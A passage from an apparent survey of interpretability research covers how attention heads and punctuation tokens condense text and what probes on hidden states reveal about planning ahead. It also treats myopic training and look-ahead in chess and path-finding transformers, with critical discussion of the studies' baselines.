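1. The hidden states at "incredible" and "enjoyed" contain positive sentiment.
2. Two heads in layer 7 of the 12 write that sentiment into the hidden state at the second "movie".
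3. Heads at the final "is" read the sentiment from "movie", and also directly from "incredible" and "enjoyed", and write it where the model predicts the next word.

The summary is therefore stored in the hidden state at "movie", not in any head. Some heads build it and others read it. Saying that "a head summarises the text" confuses building the summary with storing and reading it.

Pythia-2.8b, a larger model, uses more of these intermediate stops. Tigges and colleagues gave it stories in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends "John feels very". The information about John's dislike of parties first moved from that phrase to the comma after it. Some heads attended mainly to this comma and wrote to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads read from those tokens and moved the information to the end of the text.

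To compare the effects of the commas and the words before them, the researchers replaced values with ones from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They kept all attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't compensate by attending elsewhere. Replacing the values for the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous" by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by about as much, 37%.

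Reliance on the summaries increased with distance. Tigges and colleagues ended each statement of preference with a full stop, added irrelevant text after it, and divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops / effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

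With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. This is only a ratio, so the phrases may have lost influence without the full stops gaining any. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the motif may matter more as contexts get longer, which would make sense if a few summary tokens are easier to find than many scattered words. But 22 tokens is about the length of a sentence, which is shorter than the distances at which researchers test retrieval heads.

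They also looked for the motif in real one-sentence film reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from the hidden states of all tokens lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered it by 18 points, nearly half as much. The difference between the logits of "positive" and "negative" shrank by 71% when they removed the direction at all tokens and by 18% when they removed it only at the commas, so the commas accounted for a smaller share of this effect, about a quarter.

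Replacing each comma's entire state with an average comma state lowered the score by 19 points, almost the same as removing the sentiment alone. For this task, the commas seem to have contributed little besides sentiment. This is a very limited form of condensation, because whether a reviewer liked a film can be represented on a single scale. A useful summary of a chapter would have to include who did what.

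### Punctuation in other models

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report signs that punctuation has a broader role. They combined one token's hidden states from every layer into a single vector, then trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and from determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. Because the probe is very flexible, this result shows only that traces of the earlier text are present.

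To test whether models use the information stored in such tokens, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted the tokens from the input. On a version of BABILong with texts of up to 4,000 tokens, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.388 to 0.359 without punctuation, and to 0.360 when GPT-4o deleted only the punctuation and function words it judged unnecessary to the meaning. But deletion also makes the text odd and ungrammatical, which could lower accuracy even if commas stored nothing. Another reason to doubt that the model uses this information is that deleting all articles left its accuracy at 0.389, even though articles are determiners, which are among the best tokens for reconstructing earlier text.

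A better test is to change the hidden states and leave the text alone. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-2 small and larger DeepSeek and Gemma models on short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, at one layer at a time, they zeroed the hidden states of the punctuation to see whether they were necessary, and zeroed all the others to see whether those of the punctuation were sufficient.

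Punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 figure probably overstates how much information full stops store. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient, but it comes at the end of these puzzles, where a model forms its answer, so an ordinary word in that position might have passed the same test. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

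Chauhan and colleagues also tested the full stops directly. They ran each model on a puzzle that began "Dave is nice", replaced the state at the first full stop with the one from "Ben is purple", and asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the "Ben is purple" text in just over 20% of cases at most layers but in about 60% at layer 4. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the whole first sentence lost much of its effect by that layer, as expected if the fact had moved from the words into the full stop. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

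Some models store a fact in a full stop, and others apparently don't. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma's longer context window, or its training on another model's outputs, might explain the difference, but three models aren't enough to tell. The results do show that finding the motif in Pythia isn't enough reason to assume a new model has it.

Hidden states can at least represent more than one quality such as sentiment. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated the internal representations of seven language models with a formula that pairs each word with its role:

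representation ≈ W (Σ wordᵢ ⊗ roleᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b are a learned matrix and vector. Because of the pairing, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get different representations, whereas a bag of tokens would represent them identically. When McCoy and colleagues substituted the formula's output for the model's own representation, the model's behaviour changed little. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This makes a summary of who did what more plausible, although the example is a single short sentence.

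Engineers can also build summary tokens into a model. The OneRec Team's *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that inserts a learned token after every eight tokens of text and, in three layers out of four, lets the model read distant text only through those inserted tokens. The design did well on long-context tests, so summary tokens can work when the architecture forces a model to use them. This isn't evidence that ordinary models rely on commas this way.

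### One head and a long passage

None of these experiments shows one head condensing a long passage. The retrieval heads find information thousands of tokens away, but in these tests that information is a short fact. The sentiment heads condense only a phrase or a sentence.

The closest case combines retrieval and condensing. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered records about cities through passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B how many there were. When the model had to answer immediately, some heads attended to many records together from the token just before the answer. They measured each head's coverage, or how evenly it spread its attention over the records. A head that attended equally to eight records out of ten and ignored the other two would have a coverage of 80%. The 32 heads they selected averaged 81%, so individual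 heads read most of the relevant text in one operation.

They then ablated all 32 at that token. The model's count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true number, against 4.0% when they ablated random heads from the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, ablating six such heads changed the count by 24.7%, against 6.0% for random ones. The model therefore needs these heads to combine distant records, but because the experiment ablated them as a group, it doesn't show that any one of them produces the total. In Qwen3-8B, these heads are mostly in layers 22 to 29 of 36, somewhat earlier than the top LOCOS heads.

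The heads may not do the counting either. A head's attention weights sum to one, so if all its attention went to records with identical values, it would write the same output for ten records as for three. Some of the counting may happen earlier, because the hidden state at the end of each record roughly indicates how many records have appeared so far. A simple classifier could identify that number, out of ten possibilities, from the state in 46% of cases. But when Shan and colleagues steered the state at the last record along the direction that a probe had found for this number, the final count didn't reliably rise or fall as intended. This test therefore didn't show that the model uses the information in that form.

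This condensation is also unreliable, even though it produces a single number. In passages of only 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy across 12 groups of models was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and zero with 20. Letting the models reason in writing first raised accuracy by an average of 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. While reasoning, they listed the records one by one, and the heads that Shan and colleagues examined attended mainly to the next record on the list. On the same Qwen3-8B inputs, a classifier could read the running count from the hidden states at the listed items 98% of the time, compared with 46% at the original records.

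## Probing: what hidden states reveal about text not yet written

Researchers can also train probes to predict text that a model has not yet written, using only the hidden states it has computed so far. Such probes beat chance at predicting the next few tokens, the subject of the next paragraph and some features of a whole answer. But a reader could often guess these things from the text so far, and few of the studies measured how well the text alone predicts them.

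### A few tokens from a single state

Pal, Sun and colleagues began this line of research in *Future Lens* (2023) by asking how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", so the test is whether it also contains "York".

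The simpler of the two approaches trains a linear map from the hidden state to the later token. The other copies the state into a second run of the model, on an unrelated prompt, and checks whether that run also produces "New York City". The second approach worked best with a learned prompt, a set of ten vectors tuned to bring out what the copied state contains.

With the learned prompt, predictions of later tokens were right more than 48% of the time at the best layer. The tests covered up to three tokens beyond the next one. For the token after next, a baseline that used word-pair frequencies was right 20.1% of the time. Accuracy peaked at layer 14, halfway up the model, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. Accuracy also depended on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. The learned prompt got the token after next right in 26% of cases when that confidence was below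 30%, and in 95% when it was above 90%.

The 48% figure probably overstates what the state contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The learned-prompt runs also included the real tokens between the state and the target, so a test for "York" supplied the word "New", after which "York" is a good guess anyway. The linear maps, which used only the state, were right about 25% of the time at layer 14, not far above the word-pair baseline. Running the learned prompt with "New" but without the copied state would have shown how much the state added.

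### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole next paragraph from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the blank line before it. In one method, they copied the states into a run with an empty prompt and let the model write from there. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to the 1,024 numbers that a separate network uses to represent a piece of text, and that network turned the numbers back into words.

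They then scored each result for similarity to the paragraph the model originally wrote next. The copied states averaged 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. The model scored 0.20 from an empty prompt, 0.50 when it also had the paragraph's first five tokens, and 0.82 when it rewrote the paragraph from all the preceding text. The states were about as useful as the paragraph's first five tokens.

The hidden states were a better guide to the subject of the upcoming text than to its details. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as being on the same subject as the original or a related one, but only 3% as sharing details and some supporting facts with it. For the copied states, the figures were 43% and 15%. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to predict an outline of the whole document from the states at the end of the prompt. The subject matched at least loosely in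 61% of cases, but only 24% shared even basic details.

In Gemma-2-9B, information about the next paragraph appeared abruptly. Pochinkov and colleagues copied states from tokens around a break between two topics. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They infer that the model forms or refines its plan at the break. But the prompts in their main experiment listed the topics to cover, so a head at the break could simply have retrieved the next topic from the prompt, as retrieval heads do in needle-in-a-haystack tests.

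The same problem affects their test of which layers matter. The prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. For the break between the paragraphs, they combined the lower-layer states from one version with the upper-layer states from the other, then inserted the mixed states into an otherwise empty prompt. Layers 25 to 35 of the 42-layer model (a relative depth of 0.6 to 0.8) had the most influence on the topic of the output. The test shows that these states can determine the next topic, but not that the model relies on them when the instructions are also in its context.

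### Features of a whole answer

Dong and colleagues looked further ahead. They took the states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six features of the answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a mathematics problem
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the multiple-choice option it would pick after explaining its reasoning
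- whether that option would be correct
- whether it would agree with true statements and disagree with false ones

Probes on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B beat chance on all six features. In the chat models, their predictions of length and number of steps followed the true values closely. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less well. Within a model family, larger models gave better results. The probes predicted length and number of steps best from the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option best from later layers.

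Dong and colleagues also applied the probes while the model was writing. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the answer and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. However, they had trained these probes on states from the end of the prompt. If the model later stored the same information in a different form, or at a different token, accuracy would fall even though the model still had the information.

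### A predictable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 shows why a probe's success at predicting later text is weak evidence of planning. To write "6" after "4", the model needs a state that represents the number 4. A probe that adds 6 to that number correctly predicts the third number after it, 10. A probe that adds 200 predicts the hundredth, 204. Such probes can be perfectly accurate at any distance even though the model never computes anything beyond the next number.

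Ordinary text can be predictable in the same way. In one of Dong and colleagues' questions, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the options for where he might go include "populated areas" and "the desert". Anyone who reads the question can predict how the answer will end, whether the model settles on it at once or only after writing its explanation. Similarly, a duck is more likely to appear in a story that begins beside a pond than in one set in a kitchen.

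A fair test therefore compares the probe with a predictor that has only the text so far. This comparison needs some care. The hidden state h is computed from the text x, so it can't contain more information about the later text y than x does:

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With unlimited computing power, a text-only predictor would do at least as well as the probe. It could run the language model itself, as Pochinkov and colleagues did to get their score of 0.82, which is a ceiling rather than a baseline.

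A hidden state can make information easier to extract because the model has already done some of the computation. A suitable baseline is a predictor of about the same size as the probe, trained on the same examples, but given the words or a simple summary of them as input. If the probe predicts more accurately than the baseline, the model has already computed something useful about the later text. If the two do equally well, as they would on the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, the probe's success is no evidence that the model has prepared anything.

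Of these three studies, Pal and colleagues' comes closest to such a baseline with its word-pair frequencies, but these ignore almost all of the preceding text. Pochinkov and colleagues' empty prompt contains none of that text, and their five-token head start comes from the paragraph they were trying to predict. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing. For length, they also asked the models to estimate how long their own answers would be. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. This shows that the models are bad at reporting the length, but the wording of a question could still predict it. For example, "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. The link between wording and length would probably hold in other datasets too, so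 the probes' success on new datasets doesn't rule out that they rely on it.

### Swapping the states that predict the animal

Dong and colleagues left open whether the states they probed influence the answer. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story task. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked each model to continue with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals.

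The probes worked again for Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. F1 combines the share of each animal's cases that the probe finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Scores were near 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. They replaced the states at the first prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from the second prompt. If these states determined the animal, the model should now write the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and in more than 70% of cases the animal didn't change. The swap had more effect in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen3 models.

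This is strong evidence that the states at the last token don't determine the animal by themselves, though they might still contribute to the choice. The swap left the states for the original story sentence in place, so the model could still use that sentence when it named an animal. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if several features determine the animal, a researcher would have to find and change all of them to see a strong effect.

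They doubt that the model plans backwards here either. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but "small" and "curious" would suit many other animals. The model could have written everything before "fox" without planning for that word, whereas "an" has to match "accountant".

### How the horizon depends on the task

If some later text can be predicted from earlier text without a plan, it helps to study tasks where researchers know how much look-ahead is needed. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on two such tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, where mostly local rules determine the next token. In the other, it read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote a route from a start to a goal.

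They didn't train a probe to predict particular tokens. Instead, they trained a network to compress all the states that the model computed on the prompt, except those in the last layer, into a single code from a fixed set. They compressed the last-layer state behind each later token in the same way, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

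Here p(a, b) is the share of examples in which code a for the prompt occurs with code b for the later token. The mutual information is zero if the codes are unrelated, and grows as one code narrows down the other. Because compression discards information, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within an experiment and don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

In the grammar task, the prompt's states contained about a fifth as much information about the state ten tokens later as about the state that produced the next token. In the route task, the information didn't fade steadily with distance. On short routes, which pass through two points between start and goal, the prompt's states were more informative about the second point than about the first. This would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal, as a person might. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues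 also suggest that the list of connections leaves less uncertainty about the point next to the goal.

They then tested whether the model keeps track of valid routes that it doesn't write. Each graph had two valid routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For the cases that the model solved, they divided the prompt states' information about the unused valid route by their information about the decoy:

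| Training | Route length | Information ratio, unused route to decoy | Routes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Short | 7.60 | 92% |
| Predict the next token | Long | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens at once | Short | 6.29 | 88% |
| Predict several tokens at once | Long | 1.82 | 85% |

Comparing with the decoy is more informative than comparing with chance. If the states merely reflected whatever was in the graph, the ratio should be close to one. A ratio above one suggests that the model has partly separated valid routes from invalid ones. It could have done this without comparing the two valid routes, though, since searching back from the goal would find both.

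Larger models don't necessarily look far ahead when they reason in writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this on 12 tasks, from general knowledge to logic puzzles. They trained probes to predict the final answer from a model's hidden states at each token of its written reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained to reason through the tasks.

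In the Parity task, the model gets a series of digits and must say whether a certain digit occurs an even or an odd number of times. While the model worked through the series, keeping count, the probe's accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance. It exceeded 90% only after the last digit. The probes were also near chance at the start of two other tasks that need many explicit steps: deciding whether two points lie on the same loop, and finding the largest sum obtainable from part of a list of numbers.

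Parity is the reverse of the 0, 2, 4, 6 example. The prompt contains every digit, so a simple counting program could compute the answer before the model wrote a word, yet the probe cannot detect it in the hidden states. The models were also close to chance on Parity when they had to answer without written reasoning, so it seems unlikely that the hidden states contain the answer in a form the probe can't read.

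On easier tasks, probes could predict the answer from early hidden states to some extent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a rough impression from pattern matching, because the probes' predictions became stable only near the end of the reasoning. Dong and colleagues' success on multiple-choice questions about common sense and social situations fits this explanation. Their probes may have detected answers that the model could recognise from the question without planning the explanation in between. But Xu and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, not with a predictor trained on the question's text, so the early states may reveal no more about the answer than that text does.

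### Predictability that grows with the model's own text

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a model's plans become steadier as it writes. A prompt written by a person differs somewhat from text the model would produce, so the model is at first uncertain which continuation fits. As its own output builds up, the context becomes more familiar and this uncertainty decreases.

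Yan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to list random guesses at the heights of British adults. Each model produced 69 lists of 60 numbers, each starting from a different height. The researchers used the hidden state at each comma to predict the third number after it, eight tokens later. The predictions came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero. The share of variation explained (R²) rose as the lists grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen.

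A simpler possible explanation for the increase is that the lists settled into a repeating pattern, which would make their later numbers as predictable as 0, 2, 4, 6. The models always chose the most probable token, so everything in a list followed from its first number. Yan and colleagues asked for independent guesses to reduce this problem, but a model may not follow that instruction. They could have tested this explanation by predicting each height from the last few heights in the list, but they don't report such a baseline.

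The regressions may also have overfit. Each used only 69 lists, with 3,584 or 4,096 numbers describing each state. With so many inputs, even LASSO can fit accidental patterns, and Yan and colleagues don't describe a test on lists left out of the fit. Overfitting alone wouldn't obviously make R² rise along the list, since the number of lists was the same at every point, but more regular lists would.

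A second experiment used outputs instead of hidden states to test whether unfamiliar text causes the early errors. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and continued the series with 64 of their own. They then started again with only their own numbers as examples. If unfamiliar text causes the errors, the first new number should now be closer to the distribution's true mean. For Llama, the average first number moved significantly closer in three of seven conditions, but significantly further away in two. Qwen showed no significant change in any condition.

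### What the probes show about attention heads

None of these probing studies measured individual heads, and a successful probe doesn't identify the component that supplied the information. But heads must have been involved in some cases. If the state at a blank line contains information about a topic named in the prompt, one or more heads moved that information there.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account of heads gathering earlier text, but only indirectly. In an eight-layer model trained on web text, they measured how much information the states of the last 16 prompt tokens shared with the state that produced the next token. The final token's state contained most of that information, and the states of the 15 tokens before it added much less.

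To link a head to look-ahead information, a researcher could train the same probes on that head's output, or ablate the head and see whether the probe still works. In this group of studies, only Hanna and Ameisen ablated heads, and they did so for rhyme, not for the animals. They took couplets that the models had rhymed correctly and disrupted the attention patterns of the heads relevant to rhyming. The share that still rhymed fell far below 100%.

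## Models trained for the test: when computing ahead is required

If later text is predictable, a probe can predict it even when the model has computed nothing for it in advance. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a task where they know what the model must compute ahead of time, or by changing the training so that it doesn't reward preparation. Experiments of both kinds show that attention heads can take part in look-ahead when the task rewards it. On ordinary English, however, a small model performs almost as well when its training doesn't reward preparation.

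### Training a model to ignore later tokens

Training traces each prediction error back through the computation that produced it, and the resulting signal, called the gradient, determines how the weights change. Because attention heads read hidden states from earlier tokens, the gradient from an error at one token also reaches the computation at those earlier tokens.

Wu and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs, block this path in what they call myopic training. The model still reads earlier hidden states, but the training program treats them as fixed numbers and sends no gradient into the computation behind them. Each token's computation therefore learns only to improve its own prediction. Later tokens can still use any breadcrumbs it leaves, but nothing encourages pre-caching. The researchers train an ordinary model and a myopic one on the same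 data and compare their average errors, or losses:

myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model

They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. It must then output

yₙ = xₙ, if the switch is off

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if the switch is on

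A two-layer model can do this by computing sin(10xₙ) in its first layer at position n, where the result is useless, so that a second-layer head can collect ten such results later. Otherwise, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and process them all at once, which is much harder.

With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when it rarely needed them. With the switch on 1% of the time, about 90% of the sines are never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but its loss was only 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Linear probes also found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary model's first-layer states. The raw numbers have almost no linear relationship with these sines, so the probes could not have computed the sines from the raw numbers alone.

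### A small gap in English

Wu and colleagues then trained models with GPT-2 small's architecture from scratch on 4.6 million English passages, each cut to 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means the myopic model typically gives the correct next token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model. The myopic model keeps 94% of the improvement from reading earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs account for most of the value of context in these short passages.

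A small gap shows that a model can do almost as well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still do a lot of it. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another model that took its hidden states for earlier tokens from the trained ordinary model. This model could use all its computation for the next token because the ordinary model had already done any preparation. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model's current prediction only slightly worse.

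Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They suggest that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot. But the Pythia models had already been through ordinary training before the researchers trained them further on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The gap therefore reflects how well each model adapts when training stops rewarding pre-caching, which may differ from how well it would have done had it never learned to pre-cache. The gap may be larger in larger models because they need longer to adapt.

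Pre-caching doesn't have to involve information about future text. When a model computes the sine of a number, it is processing input it has already read. A language model could similarly work out whom "she" refers to in case that is useful at a later token, without representing any future word. The myopia gap measures all such preparation together.

### Features that help only at other positions

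Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give another explanation for why hidden states contain information that doesn't help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps with the immediate prediction at some positions, the model may also compute it at positions where it doesn't help. They call this circuit sharing. Finding such a feature in a hidden state is therefore not enough to establish pre-caching.

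One artificial task seems to require pre-caching. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. A two-layer model can solve the task if a first-layer head marks each token that follows an "A", so that a second-layer head can find the marked tokens later. The marks don't help predict the random first half. Myopic models could not learn the task, whether or not they used the same weights for both halves.

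Rofin and colleagues also trained a model on random games of Othello and estimated how each part of the gradient shaped its representation of the board. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, errors at later moves helped the representation develop through pre-caching, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on their measure of influence. The interval for circuit sharing was 2.93 to 9.91. Pre-caching therefore contributed, but circuit sharing probably contributed more.

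Computing the current prediction and preparing for later ones might also interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by adding an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position, while distant later tokens can read only the original one. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Some of that gain came from the additional computation, because the loss also fell by 0.021 and 0.048 in a control that used the extra position for both tasks. Separating the tasks therefore accounts for only about 0.02, and this figure was nearly constant across all five model sizes, so interference doesn't appear to grow with size. In Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, preparing for later predictions worsened the current one by a similarly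 small amount.

### Heads that read the squares of later moves

Chess lets researchers study look-ahead in a network that was not built for an interpretability experiment. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They switched off the program's separate search procedure, leaving only the network, which takes in one board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. The network is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 heads and treats the 64 squares as tokens. Unlike the tokens in a language model, every square can attend to every other.

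The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a much smaller network found difficult. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that spoiled Leela's solution but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then patched one square's state at a time from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the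 log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Patching heads individually showed that one head, the twelfth in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often attends from the landing square of the player's first move to the landing square of their second, from g6 to h4 in the example. This brings information about the later move to the square where the network can use it to choose the current one. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

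Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles that continued beyond the player's second move, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing information from the piece's landing square to any square except the one it came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

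A probe trained to predict where the player's second move would land was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The move was not obvious, since the smaller network assigned it a probability of 10% or less even when given the board just before that move. Without this check, the probe's accuracy might only have shown that the move was easy to predict. Together with the patching and ablation, the probe result is strong evidence that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one.

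But the account of the head in layer 12 may not apply generally. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the remaining puzzles, zeroing the head's other weights did more damage than zeroing the single weight, so the head may have a different function there. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, likewise found that look-ahead in Leela varies greatly with the position, though the network can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead in determining the output.

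### Working backwards from a goal

Jenner and colleagues could not describe Leela's full procedure, but Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues came much closer to a full description of a smaller network in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024). They trained a transformer to find routes through trees, which are branching networks where every point except the root has exactly one parent. The prompt lists the connections between 16 points and names the goal and the root, and the model must write the route from the root to the goal. Nothing at a fork shows which branch leads to the goal, but tracing the route up from the goal involves no choices.

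The model has six layers with one head each, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. On short routes, it chooses each next point as follows:

1. The head in layer 1 copies the name of each parent into the hidden state at its child, and copies the goal into the state at the current token.
2. The head in layer 2 finds the goal among the children and copies its parent to the current token.
3. The heads in later layers repeat this with the parent just found, moving up one level per layer until they reach the branch that the model should take.

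To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same point at the relevant height above the goal. If the head outputs only the name of that point, the replacement should make no difference. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on routes of up to five steps, the most that five layers of climbing can cover.

For longer routes, the model also works upwards from other points in parallel. It stores these partial routes at commas and other tokens whose content it no longer needs, then combines them at the current token. Patching the stored routes had no effect on routes of up to four steps and almost none at five, but a substantial effect on longer ones. Commas therefore store the results of a search here, as they stored sentiment in Pythia. As a fallback, the model's last two layers favour branches that don't end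 immediately.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' route-finding models may have worked backwards too, but a model can write this search out instead of doing it internally. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

### Stacking blocks with a language model

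In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for similar behaviour in the language models Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. They trained the models further on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player moves coloured blocks into a given arrangement. Each plan alternated between picking up a block and putting it down, and the models filled in the colours. On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, they completed 61% and 63% of the plans correctly.

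Men and colleagues analysed 400 of the successful cases. They multiplied attention weights by their gradients, and the results suggested that the heads drew mainly on the goal arrangement and on recent steps. At the first step, a probe could predict the sixth step with 51% accuracy, and accuracy improved as the sixth step approached. But the prompt already contains the goal, so a probe could do fairly well by picking up traces of it. In their example, the goal includes "gray on black" and the last step is to stack gray on black.

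They also intervened by setting the attention keys of the colours in all earlier steps to zero, then restoring one step at a time. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24, which they take as causal evidence of look-ahead. A simpler explanation is that each written step changes where the blocks are, so a model that chooses one step at a time would also need to read the earlier ones. The masking was also incomplete, because a key of zero gives an attention score of zero, not a weight of zero, so the heads could still read the masked words. The study shows that these models use the goal and earlier steps, but its evidence that they prepare later steps is much weaker than the evidence from Leela or the path-finding model.

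### From puzzles to prose

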